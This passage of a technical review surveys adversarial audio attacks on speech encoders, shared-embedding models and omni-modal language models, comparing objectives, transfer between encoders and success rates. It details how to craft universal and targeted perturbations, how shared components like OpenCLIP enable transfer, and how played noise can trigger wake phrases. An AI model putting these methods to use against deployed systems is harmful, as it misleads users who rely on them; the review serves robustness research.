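| Task and encoder | Gaussian noise | Perturbation from the other encoder | Perturbation from the same encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, wav2vec 2.0 (word error rate) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 19.2% |
| Speech recognition, HuBERT (word error rate) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 26.8% |
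| Intent, wav2vec 2.0 (accuracy) | 93.7% | 88.3% | 55.7% |
| Intent, HuBERT (accuracy) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 69.7% |

The noise control makes this evidence unusually clear, because noise of the same strength left HuBERT almost unaffected, while the optimised perturbation made it get about a quarter of the words wrong. Wu and colleagues also measured how far each kind of input change moved wav2vec 2.0's features, as a share of their original length. Gaussian noise moved them by 30% but barely affected speech recognition, so features can evidently move a fair distance without harm if the direction is arbitrary. The perturbation computed on wav2vec 2.0 itself moved them by 81%.

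These figures probably understate what a fully informed attacker could do, because someone who also had the weights of the small network on top could aim for wrong words instead of large changes in the features. The perturbations were hard to hear, but perhaps not inaudible. In a listening test much like the ABX test described earlier, five listeners were right 58.9% of the time, slightly better than guessing. If each judged all 36 pairs, that is 106 correct answers out of 180.

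A year later, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) went further in *Watch What You Pretrain For* and blamed the pretraining. Earlier work had found it very difficult to compute a targeted perturbation on one speech recogniser and use it successfully on another large one. Olivier and colleagues succeeded against recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and two similar encoders. They then varied the training and concluded that self-supervised learning was the main reason the attacks transferred. This contradicts the hope that learning to fill in masked speech makes features harder to attack. However, the finding covers only transferred attacks, and doesn't show that self-supervised models do worse when the attacker has their weights.

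It remains unclear whether HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 makes the better surrogate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, perturbations from HuBERT did more damage to wav2vec 2.0 than the reverse. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found the opposite, with average word error rates of 11.3% when perturbations were transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT and 8.4% in the other direction. Both studies found that some of the damage carries over between the encoders.

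An attacker could probably disturb AV-HuBERT's audio features too, because its training method is so close to HuBERT's. However, HuBERT processes the waveform with a stack of convolutional layers, whereas AV-HuBERT applies one linear layer to the energy in 26 frequency bands. None of these experiments included video of a face, so they can't show how much seeing the lips would compensate for disturbed audio.

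### AutoAttack on shared-embedding encoders

Liao and colleagues tested shared-embedding encoders directly by attacking ImageBind and two later models built on the same idea, LanguageBind and UniBind. ImageBind aligns every kind of input with images, while LanguageBind aligns them with text. UniBind aligns them with class centres, which are vectors it derives from descriptions written by language models.

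They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual training loss, and the other pushes the input towards particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square, changes random patches of the input and keeps the changes that help, so it needs only the model's scores. Square may therefore succeed even when the model's gradients are useless, in which case the tester will not mistake a failed search for a robust model.

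The standard version of AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. If two attacks each fool a different half of the clips, accuracy is 50% under either one alone, but zero if an attacker can try both. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) applies the same rule in tests of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a similar encoder, WavLM.

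Liao and colleagues tested sound on ESC-50, a collection of environmental recordings in 50 classes, and video on UCF-101, which has 101 classes of human action. They did not report video results for ImageBind.

| Encoder and input | Clean accuracy | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind, sound | 94.7% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| UniBind, sound | 70.6% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
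| ImageBind, sound | 57.1% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| LanguageBind, video | 71.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniBind, video | 74.3% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The three models differ widely in clean accuracy on sound, but the more accurate ones were no more robust to the attack. At 2/255, it made between 88% and 89% of each model's correct answers wrong. At 8/255, the accuracy of all three fell below the 2% expected from guessing.

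Quadrupling the cap lowered UniBind's accuracy on video only from 20.3% to 12.5%, while LanguageBind's was already close to zero at the smallest cap. UniBind may be more robust on some videos, or the attacks may have missed perturbations that exist, since a large enough cap should allow any video to be turned into another. Running the attacks for longer, or raising the cap until accuracy reaches zero, would help to show which explanation is right.

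At 2/255, each of the three models lost a larger share of its correct answers on ImageNet photographs than on sounds, and LanguageBind lost the largest share on video. The results for sound therefore do not support Liao and colleagues' conclusion that inputs other than images and video are especially vulnerable. However, a perturbation of 2/255 does not mean the same thing for a pixel as for a spectrogram cell, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

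### How a small shift changes the label

These encoders assign each input to the class whose vector c_k is closest to the input's vector u. The score of class k is the cosine of the angle between u and c_k, which equals the dot product u · c_k when both vectors have length 1.

Even the highest-scoring label can have a low cosine similarity to the sound. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports that in ImageBind, sounds have an average cosine of 0.11 with their own label and 0.01 with a random one. Sounds and texts lie in somewhat separate regions of the space, and training rewards ranking the right label above the others rather than a high cosine in itself.

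Take a recording whose scores match these averages, 0.11 for "dog" and 0.01 for "rain", and let the two label vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The distance between them is then √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. The attacker moves u by 0.10 in the direction from "dog" to "rain":

- The score for "dog" falls by 0.05, to 0.06.
- The score for "rain" rises by 0.05, to 0.06.

The scores are now equal, and any further movement changes the label. Rescaling u to length 1 multiplies both scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. The vector has turned by less than six degrees. With 50 classes, changing the label is even easier, because some wrong label will usually score higher than a random one.

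A random shift rarely has this effect. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, typically only about 1/32 of a random shift's length lies along any particular direction. The shift would therefore need a length of about 3.2 to move u by 0.10 towards "rain", which is more than three times the length of u. Noise in the recording may not produce a purely random shift, but there is no reason to expect that shift to favour "rain".

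These tests each involve only one encoder. When Liao and colleagues attack a recording of a dog, the model isn't also given a picture of the dog. The fall from 94.7% to 10.9% therefore shows how sensitive LanguageBind's audio encoder is, but the experiment doesn't test whether a clean visual stream would protect the model.

### Adversarial illusions

Zhang and colleagues used the same weakness for a targeted attack. They perturb a sound or an image until its vector lies close to that of some unrelated content in another modality, such as a text, and call the result an adversarial illusion. The attacker picks a target y and uses PGD to

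minimise 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(y)) over δ,

where E stands for the encoder that fits each kind of input. They matched 100 recordings with random text labels and counted how often the perturbed recording received the attacker's label. Besides ImageBind they attacked AudioCLIP, which adds sound to CLIP, an encoder for images and text.

| Cap ε | ImageBind, attacker's label | ImageBind, average cosine with the target | AudioCLIP, attacker's label |
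|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1% | 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 13% | 0.11 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 0.28 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.78 | 99% |

The columns for ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which looks much weaker, can't be compared because the caps limit the change to the mel spectrogram for ImageBind and to the waveform for AudioCLIP. The ImageBind results also don't establish that a playable sound would have the same effect.

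With perturbations capped at 0.05, the altered sounds had a similarity of 0.78 to the attacker's text, while genuine sounds had a similarity of only 0.11 to their own labels. ImageBind labelled only 23% of the unaltered recordings correctly, so the attacker could make it produce a chosen wrong label more reliably than it produced the right one. Zhang and colleagues did not report a control with random noise of the same size, though such a control matters less for a targeted attack.

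### One perturbation, many applications

In an application built on such an encoder, the encoder computes a vector E(x), and a second model g turns the vector into a label, a search result, a picture or a text. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about g, because if E(x + δ) is nearly the same as E(y), then g(E(x + δ)) will usually be close to g(E(y)). A perturbed recording can therefore also affect applications that the attacker has never heard of, including ones built later.

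Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in several applications. With perturbations capped at 0.05, searching a collection of captions with a perturbed recording returned the attacker's caption 99% of the time. They also perturbed photographs by up to 16/255 and passed the ImageBind vectors to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from them. A separate classifier assigned 64% of the generated pictures to the attacker's class and none to the original class. With unperturbed photographs, only 42% of the generated pictures matched the original class.

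However, closeness to a text is not always enough to control a generator. Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, attributed this to the separation between modalities. In one example, a photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with an artificial picture of a tiger, but 0.29 with the text "A huge tiger". Their method, CrossFire, therefore converts the target into the same modality as the file under attack. To make a recording resemble the sentence "A tiger is barking", they generated a sound from the sentence, then moved the recording's vector towards the sound's vector.

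With ImageBind and a cap of 0.05, this raised the share of generated pictures that showed a tiger from 76% to 94%. For PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind vectors as input, the share of texts containing the word "tiger" rose from 51% to 86%. At a cap of 0.01, the share of pictures showing a tiger rose more, from 19% to 87%.

These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. All the audio tests used the same target sentence, so it's uncertain how well the method works for other sentences. Dou and colleagues also repeated the test with AudioCLIP, and the share of successful pictures was within one percentage point of the ImageBind result at every cap. That is odd, given how differently the two encoders responded in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

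Attacks can also transfer between models that share components. ImageBind took its image encoder from OpenCLIP, and when Zhang and colleagues perturbed images using only OpenCLIP, ImageBind gave 100% of them the attacker's label. Anyone who can download OpenCLIP can therefore attack ImageBind's image input without access to ImageBind itself. The same images almost never worked on AudioCLIP, which was built from a different type of image network. Perturbations computed on both types of network together succeeded on 100% of images in ImageBind and 90% in AudioCLIP, although the AudioCLIP figure is for a partly trained version.

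### Would a clean picture outweigh the sound?

An application could combine a perturbed sound with a clean picture by adding their vectors, as Girdhar and colleagues did for unperturbed inputs. Each label's score is then proportional to the sum of its cosines with the sound and the picture, which Zhang and colleagues' averages allow us to estimate roughly. A clean picture has an average cosine of 0.29 with its own label and 0.09 with a random one. The perturbed sound might still have a cosine of up to 0.11 with the right label, whose total would then be between 0.29 and 0.40.

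| Cap on the sound | Attacker's label, from picture and sound | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.09 + 0.11 = 0.20 | Right label wins |
| 0.01 | 0.09 + 0.28 = 0.37 | Too close to call |
| 0.05 | 0.09 + 0.78 = 0.87 | Attacker's label wins |

On this estimate, the picture protects the model from weak attacks but not from stronger ones, as in the linear example. The estimate uses averages from separate collections of pictures and sounds, ignores all other labels, and assumes that the application gives both vectors equal weight. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report such an experiment, although ImageBind's weights are public and the experiment would require little more than adding a clean vector to attacks they had already run.

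## Testing omni-modal models through the audio alone

*SOUNDBREAK* reports the most direct published test of whether clean video protects an omni-modal model from an attack on its audio. Hussain and colleagues added the same perturbation to the soundtracks of 2,000 clips, left the video and questions unchanged, and made 96% of VideoLLaMA 2's correct answers wrong. But that perturbation had about four times the energy of the original sound, and their attacks on two newer models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, changed only about 5% of correct answers.

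### Computing one perturbation for every clip

VideoLLaMA 2 has an audio encoder named BEATs and a language model of 28 layers. Hussain and colleagues kept all the weights fixed and adjusted only the perturbation δ. Each step of the search goes as follows:

- Add δ to the soundtrack of one training clip.
- Run the model on the altered sound, the clip's own video and a question about the clip.
- Compute a loss and its gradient with respect to every sample of δ.
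- Move δ in the direction that lowers the loss, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each sample, and cut back any sample that exceeds the cap ε.

In the main comparison, the search made 150 passes over about 2,000 questions, or 300,000 steps. A run took 20 to 25 GPU-hours, so anyone who has the model's weights can run the attack with little compute. Hussain and colleagues then added the finished perturbation to clips that the search had not used.

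The tests used three benchmarks. AVQA has multiple-choice questions about short clips of everyday scenes, and Music-AVQA has short-answer questions about musical performances. AVSD has videos of people doing ordinary things at home, which the model has to describe in its own words. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged each description against the reference information. An attack on AVSD succeeded when the verdict changed from correct to incorrect.

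### What the six objectives measure

The searches differ only in the loss. Let q be the question and y_1, …, y_m the word fragments of the correct answer. The output objective makes that answer less likely:

minimise Σ_j log p(y_j | y_1, …, y_{j−1}, a + δ, v, q) over δ.

This is the ordinary untargeted attack, and the only one of the six that uses the correct answer. The encoder objective instead tries to change what the language model receives from the audio branch. Let e_i(a) be the i-th of the N vectors that the encoder and its projector produce from the sound a. The attacker then solves

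minimise (1/N) Σ_i cos(e_i(a), e_i(a + δ)) over δ.

A cosine of 1 means that the attacked vector points the same way as the clean one, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The formula includes neither the video nor the question, so an attacker who uses it does nothing to counter the video. This makes the attack an informative test of whether the video helps the model resist it.

Three objectives target attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the language model draws on every other. One lowers the total attention to the video, one raises the total attention to the audio, and one pushes the whole attention pattern towards random values. The sixth, the hidden-state objective, is like the encoder objective but compares the clean and attacked vectors at every layer and position of the language model.

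Hussain and colleagues also minimised the sum of all six losses with equal weights, although the losses differ greatly in scale. The encoder loss lies between −1 and 1, while an attention loss adds up values from every layer and position and can be thousands of times as large. The combined attack may therefore mostly target attention.

### Results on VideoLLaMA 2

The table gives attack success rates for perturbations computed on AVQA, with the SI-SNR of each.

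| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | SI-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six combined | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% | −6.23 dB |
| Encoder | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% | −1.77 dB |
| Audio attention | 56.21% | 9.81% | 43.85% | 0.33 dB |
| Vision attention | 18.72% | 7.94% | 49.34% | −1.02 dB |
| Random attention | 17.24% | 9.81% | 45.67% | 0.05 dB |
| Hidden states | 15.13% | 10.28% | 41.53% | 0.56 dB |
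| Output | 10.27% | 10.74% | 50.43% | −11.48 dB |

On AVQA, VideoLLaMA 2 answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with clean audio. Its accuracy fell to 11.0% under the encoder attack and to 3.9% under the combined attack.

Questions about music are vulnerable too, despite the low rates on Music-AVQA. When Hussain and colleagues computed the perturbation on Music-AVQA instead, the encoder objective succeeded on 89.07% of Music-AVQA questions but only 2.30% of AVQA questions. A universal perturbation evidently works on clips like those in its training set and can fail on others.

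The AVSD results are harder to interpret. Even the weakest objective succeeded on 41.53% of the videos, and perturbations computed on Music-AVQA still succeeded on 22% to 31%, though they barely affected AVQA. The judge checks the people, actions, objects and setting in each description, all of which the video shows. So these rates might mean that perturbed audio easily corrupts a description even when the video is clean, or that almost any change to the input alters the wording enough to change some verdicts. A comparison with random noise would help distinguish these explanations.

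Some of the figures for the weaker attacks on AVQA also contradict each other. If the vision-attention attack had turned 18.72% of the correct answers wrong, accuracy could be at most 82%, even if the model now got every other question right, but Hussain and colleagues report 92.0%. The random-attention and hidden-state figures have similar problems, while those for the encoder and combined attacks are consistent. It's safer to treat the rates below 20% as rough.

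### Did the sound override the picture?

An accuracy of 3.9% is far below chance, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. If the attack had only deprived the model of useful information, accuracy should not have fallen below chance.

The combined attack includes the output objective, which pushes the model away from the correct answer. That can't explain the 11.0% under the encoder attack, because the encoder objective doesn't use the answer. The altered sound may resemble something else, so the model picks the option that fits it. Or the model's replies may no longer match any of the options, in which case they count as wrong. Hussain and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the model gave, so both explanations remain possible.

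Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 796 questions from AVQA under three conditions: with video frames, with a text label for the sound, and with both. It answered 78.5% of the questions correctly in all three conditions, and could answer another 11.7% from the frames but not from the label. About 90% were therefore answerable without any sound, although lucky guesses and hints in the wording probably account for some of these. Only 0.6% required both the frames and the label.

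GPT-4 Turbo is a different model, so this isn't VideoLLaMA 2's remaining-stream accuracy. The weakest attack on AVQA, which used the output objective, offers a rough substitute. Its perturbation had 14 times the energy of the original sound, yet VideoLLaMA 2 still answered about 85% of the questions correctly. It must have got most of those answers from the video, the question or whatever original sound it could still detect under the perturbation.

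If the remaining-stream accuracy is also about 85%, then losing the sound accounts for roughly 11 points of the 92-point drop under the combined attack. The other 81 points come from questions the model could have answered without the sound. Even if VideoLLaMA 2 could answer only half of the questions from the picture, the attack would still have misled it on at least 46% of all questions.

Loudness alone is unlikely to explain the damage, because the encoder perturbation was much quieter than the one from the output objective and did far more harm. The perturbations computed on Music-AVQA also barely affected AVQA, though Hussain and colleagues do not report how loud they were. These comparisons are weaker than a proper noise control because the perturbations differ in more than loudness. The comparisons also don't replace a test with soundtracks from other clips.

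The Music-AVQA results are evidence that the attack misled the model, even without an estimate of what the picture shows. VideoLLaMA 2 answered 80.7% of the questions correctly with clean sound. An attack success rate of 89.07% leaves at most 28% correct, even if the attack fixed every original error. *FortisAVQA and MAVEN* (2025) cites a result of 54.09% for STG, a network that received only the questions and had learned from the benchmark which answers tend to go with them. That is about twice the most VideoLLaMA 2 could have scored under attack.

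### Attention and confidence

The attacks made the language model attend more to the audio but left most of its attention to the video in place. The table shows average attention on the scale that Hussain and colleagues use.

| Sound | Attention to audio | Attention to video | Success on AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.01 | 15.50 | – |
| Hidden-state attack | 13.55 | 14.43 | 15.13% |
| Encoder attack | 13.55 | 13.96 | 89.12% |
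| Vision-attention attack | 14.03 | 13.49 | 18.72% |
| Audio-attention attack | 21.49 | 13.85 | 56.21% |
| Combined attack | 29.23 | 13.30 | 96.03% |

Under the combined attack, the model's attention to the audio more than tripled, while its attention to the video fell by only 14%. The model was still attending to the video when it gave the wrong answers.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that forcing the model to attend to corrupted audio makes an attack effective. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the encoder and hidden-state attacks raised attention to the audio by the same amount, yet one succeeded about six times as often as the other. The content of the audio vectors must also matter. The encoder attack reduced the average cosine between the clean and attacked vectors to 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees.

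In another experiment, Hussain and colleagues applied the attention and hidden-state objectives to only some of the layers.

| Objective | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–18 | Layers 19–28 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio attention | 39.75% | 11.98% | 2.04% | 56.21% |
| Vision attention | 2.25% | 27.92% | 2.20% | 18.72% |
| Hidden states | 32.85% | 2.90% | 2.62% | 15.13% |

Attacks on the way the model processes sound worked best in the early layers, and the attack on attention to the video worked best in the middle ones. Attacking the last ten layers had little effect, perhaps because the model has already combined most of the evidence by then. Hussain and colleagues write that success increases substantially when they optimise all the layers together, but this is true only of audio attention. For hidden states, the first ten layers alone gave more than twice the success rate of all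 28. Lowering one of these losses causes wrong answers only indirectly, so adding more layers to the loss can make the attack worse.

The model also remained confident in its wrong answers. Hussain and colleagues measure confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each word fragment in its reply. A reply of two fragments with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. On the questions where the combined attack succeeded, average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so a system that flagged only low-confidence replies would miss many of these errors. The audio-attention attack would be easier to detect this way, because it lowered confidence from 0.935 to 0.712.

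### The most successful attack was not a quiet one

In their abstract, Hussain and colleagues report a success rate of up to 96% and say that attacks can succeed at low distortion, with an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR above 0 dB. But the attack that reached 96% met neither distortion limit, and the encoder attack met only the LPIPS limit. The most successful attack that met both limits targeted audio attention and had a success rate of 56.21%.

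Even that attack was quiet only by comparison, since at 0.33 dB the perturbation has 93% of the energy of the original sound. An attacker would have to reduce its energy by a factor of more than 90 to reach the 20 dB that Koerich and colleagues cite as a threshold for imperceptible noise. Hussain and colleagues ran no listening test. They note that starting from a recording of bells makes the perturbation sound more natural when played by itself, so a listener might hear it but mistake it for part of the scene.

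They also tested how the cap affects the encoder attack, this time running each search until the loss had not improved for ten passes over the data. The attack succeeded on 49.2% of AVQA answers with a cap of 0.3, 51.89% with 0.7 and 73.51% with 1.0. They didn't test caps below 0.3, so we don't know how well the attack would work with a much smaller one.

The 73.51% is also surprising because this search could have found the perturbation behind the 89.12% in the main comparison, since any perturbation that satisfies a smaller cap also satisfies a cap of 1.0. The search ran for longer but found a worse perturbation. Two searches with the same objective can evidently end more than 15 percentage points apart, so small differences between the objectives are hard to interpret.

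### Low success rates and unfinished searches

The output objective did worst in the main comparison but much better in other runs. The table gives its success rate on VideoLLaMA 2 for different numbers of training questions and steps.

| Training questions | Steps | Success on AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 36.76% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 64.07% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.00% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.27% |
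| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.16% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 78.82% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.15% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.93% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 73.64% |

For a given number of questions, more steps always raised the success rate. With 10,000 questions, it rose from about 2% after 100,000 steps to 79% after 200,000. Someone who stopped after 100,000 steps might have concluded that VideoLLaMA 2 was robust.

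The 10.27% success rate in the main comparison doesn't fit the rest of the table. Shorter searches succeeded far more often, on both fewer and more questions. Hussain and colleagues found that success rates are sensitive to the starting point and fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce their runs. Repeating each search from several starting points would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't support their conclusion that attacks on the encoder are inherently stronger than attacks on the output. The best output attack succeeded more often than the encoder attack in the main comparison.

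This matters most for the two Qwen models. With full access to the weights, attacks using the output objective succeeded on only 5.10% of answers for Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.40% for Qwen3-Omni. But the same objective also failed on VideoLLaMA 2 when the search went badly, and Hussain and colleagues don't report any longer searches on the Qwen models. They also tried only universal perturbations, not ones computed for each clip.

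Hussain and colleagues ran the encoder objective on both Qwen models, but they report only how far it moved the audio vectors, not how many answers it changed. The average cosine fell to 0.74 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.93 for Qwen3-Omni, compared with 0.50 for VideoLLaMA 2. The Qwen encoders may be harder to disturb, or the searches may have been less effective. The researchers used full precision for VideoLLaMA 2 to keep the gradients stable, but mixed precision, including 16-bit numbers, for the Qwen models to save memory, which might have made the gradients less reliable.

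Results with ordinary damage to the sound also suggest that the attacks on the Qwen models were weak. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged one stream at a time in 273 questions that come with text, sound and a picture or video. At the most severe setting, the accuracy of two of the models changed as follows.

| Damage to the sound | Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | Qwen3-Omni (30B) |
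|---|---|---|
| None | 68.40% | 71.20% |
| Distortion | 68.34% | 70.49% |
| Muted segments | 61.30% | 61.95% |
| Removed segments | 58.55% | 65.32% |

Distortion made almost no difference, but muting or removing segments lowered scores by 6 to 10 points. The true drop is probably larger, because human checkers had discarded about half of the muted and shortened recordings as too damaged to interpret. The questions differ from those in AVQA, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, an attacker allowed to add sound at 30% of full volume or more should be able to do at least as much damage as one who cuts parts of the soundtrack, yet the attacks on the Qwen models appear to have done less.

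These models may also have been hard to attack because they make little use of sound. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that audio-visual language models rely mainly on the picture, even for questions about sound. In one example, the video showed a helicopter while the soundtrack contained only a crying baby and a child speaking, yet Qwen2.5-Omni described the clear sound of the helicopter. An attack on the sound would have little effect on such a model, but its resistance wouldn't show that it had learned to recognise corrupted sound and use the picture instead.

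Qwen2.5-Omni does not always ignore sound, however. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) tested whether models could be made to accept that a recording contained a sound that wasn't there, such as a car horn. With Qwen2.5-Omni, the attacks succeeded in 28.32% of cases when the written question contained the false premise and 94.57% when a voice in the recording expressed it. The tests included no video, so they show only that audio input can strongly influence the model. This makes it seem even more likely that the 5.10% success rate reflects a failed search.

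All of these models have successors. VideoLLaMA 2 dates from 2024, and the Qwen team has since released Qwen3.5-Omni and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). No published study appears to have tested either of these newer Qwen models with an optimised perturbation of the audio alone.

### Rooms and quieter sounds

The version of *SOUNDBREAK* that Hussain and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 covers four models instead of three. They also simulate room acoustics by passing the sound through room impulse responses, and report that the perturbations remain effective. The result is plausible, because perturbations as strong as the original sound are much less likely to be lost in an echo than the nearly inaudible ones that Schwarzer and colleagues tested.

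A real room differs from a simulated one because the loudspeaker, the microphone and other noises also alter the sound. Sadasivan et al. (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played adversarial noise through the air to language models that take audio but no video. The noise could make the models respond as if they had heard a wake phrase such as "Hey Qwen", and could also degrade their replies to other people's requests. Nobody appears to have repeated this with a model that also has a clean view of the scene.

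Tests in rooms also need to measure loudness at both the loudspeaker and the microphone, since a perturbation that is loud beside the loudspeaker may be faint at the microphone. *Room for Error* (2026) therefore separates how noticeable an attack is at its source from how well it works on the victim model. The SI-SNR figures for the digital attacks describe only the sound that reaches the model.

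The closest 2026 test with a quieter change to the sound used ordinary speech instead of an optimised perturbation. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes adding misleading speech to video soundtracks while leaving the picture unchanged. Sixteen listeners reported whether they noticed the added voice. The table compares their ratings with the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni.

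| Volume of the added speech | Ratings in which listeners noticed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 54.7% |

The rate was already 18.3% with the speech muted. Speech that listeners usually missed raised it by only 3.6 percentage points, while the loudest speech raised it by 36.4. So a clean video did not fully protect the model from ordinary speech either, but most of the damage came at volumes that people would notice.

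An optimised perturbation at the lowest of these volumes might do much more harm, as it did to the audio-only encoders. Apparently nobody has tried this on an omni-modal model with the video left clean. An experiment could optimise a separate perturbation for each clip, keep it below the masking limit that Schwarzer and colleagues used, and compare the model's accuracy under attack with its accuracy without sound.

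## Finding out which stream the model trusts when the two disagree

A clean video can protect a model from an attack on its sound only if the model gives the video enough weight. A tester can measure this with the last of the three controls above, swapping in a soundtrack from another clip. For example, the tester can replace the sound of a church-bell video with a dog barking and check whether the model's answer matches the video or the sound.

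### How this differs from a small perturbation

Suppose, as in the linear example, that each answer's score is the sum of an audio term and a picture term. Testing with a wrong soundtrack shows how large the audio term gets with ordinary sound, while an optimised perturbation shows how far an attacker can push it within the budget ε. The result of the perturbation test also depends on how easily the attacker can disturb the encoder. With a wrong soundtrack the encoder works normally, so most errors come from how the model combines the streams.

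A model may ignore the barking dog but still fail under a perturbation, because the search can find features that no natural recording produces.

A wrong soundtrack also makes the correct answer less obvious. A faint perturbation doesn't change what a person would answer, but if the soundtrack is a barking dog, "dog" is the right answer to a question about the sound, so the question has to specify whether it is about the audio or the video.

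### Mismatched clips in MMA-Bench

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MMA-Bench. The team selected 658 short clips in which the source of the sound is visible, all from AudioSet, a labelled collection of YouTube videos. They made a mismatched copy of each clip by swapping in a soundtrack from another of the benchmark's 49 classes. Every clip comes with two questions, one asking which class best describes the visual content and the other which class best describes the sound.

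Other conditions replaced the frames with black or the sound with silence, put a false caption before the question, or added 10,000 random text tokens after it. The table shows the eight tested models' accuracy on matching and mismatched clips. ChatBridge, like PandaGPT, is an older open model that connects separate encoders to a language model. The Gemini models are Google's.

| Model | Sound question, matching | Sound question, mismatched | Visual question, matching | Visual question, mismatched |
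|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.37% | 24.95% | 97.90% | 95.28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.21% | 9.42% | 96.71% | 91.91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 59.19% | 4.04% | 94.89% | 94.11% |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 57.39% | 14.58% | 92.88% | 83.73% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 46.60% | 25.16% | 76.68% | 58.72% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 36.12% | 18.46% | 56.35% | 36.11% |
| ChatBridge | 41.61% | 7.07% | 51.64% | 54.71% |
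| PandaGPT | 13.12% | 1.18% | 28.75% | 29.79% |

For most models, a wrong picture lowers scores on questions about the sound far more than a wrong soundtrack lowers scores on questions about the picture. VideoLLaMA 2, the exception, lost 20 points on visual questions when the soundtrack was wrong and 18 on sound questions when the picture was wrong. It therefore gives sound considerable weight, which may help explain why the attack in *SOUNDBREAK* worked so well on it.

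Chen and colleagues also report the remaining-stream accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni. On visual questions, the model scored 76.68% with the matching sound, 71.49% with silence and 58.72% with the wrong sound. About 5 of the 18 points lost come from removing the matching sound, and the other 13 from the wrong sound misleading the model. An ordinary recording had this effect, whereas the optimised perturbation in *SOUNDBREAK* changed only about 5% of this model's answers. The two studies used different questions, but this is another sign that the search for that perturbation had failed.

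Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni itself to filter the clips before people checked them. This probably favours that model, so its losses are unlikely to come from clips it could not interpret.

They also conclude that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite relies almost entirely on the picture, but that can't be the whole explanation. If it answered sound questions from the picture, it should get about 95% right on matching clips, but it got 59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these questions rose from 60.37% to 95.55% when silence replaced the sound. These models evidently use the sound but often identify it wrongly.

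### Attention when the streams conflict

Chen and colleagues then measured attention in Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA 2 on 100 clips. Text received 81.29% of the attention in Qwen2.5-Omni and 56.29% in VideoLLaMA 2. They take this as a sign that text dominates, but the text includes the question and the list of possible answers, which any model has to process.

A more informative measurement leaves out the text and compares attention under the two questions. For the video positions, it is

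d = (μ_visual − μ_sound) / s,

where μ_visual and μ_sound are the average attention to the video under the visual and the sound question, and s is their pooled standard deviation. In Qwen2.5-Omni, d was positive for video positions and negative for audio positions, so the model shifted its attention towards the stream that the question named. The shift was larger on mismatched clips and peaked at layer 17 for video and layer 22 for audio. In VideoLLaMA 2, it was about the same whether or not the streams matched.

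*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* tests which stream an answer depends on by preventing the positions where the model writes its answer from attending to one of the streams. This is more direct than measuring attention, which doesn't establish which stream caused the answer. On mismatched clips, Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of the sound scored only 23%, although words decoded from its internal audio vectors scored 61.4%. Blocking attention to the video in the last layers raised the descriptions' score by about half. The model had represented the sound, but the video interfered with the model's use of it. Clean sound may therefore not help defend against attacks on the video, even when the model has recognised the sound.

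### Which stream dominates

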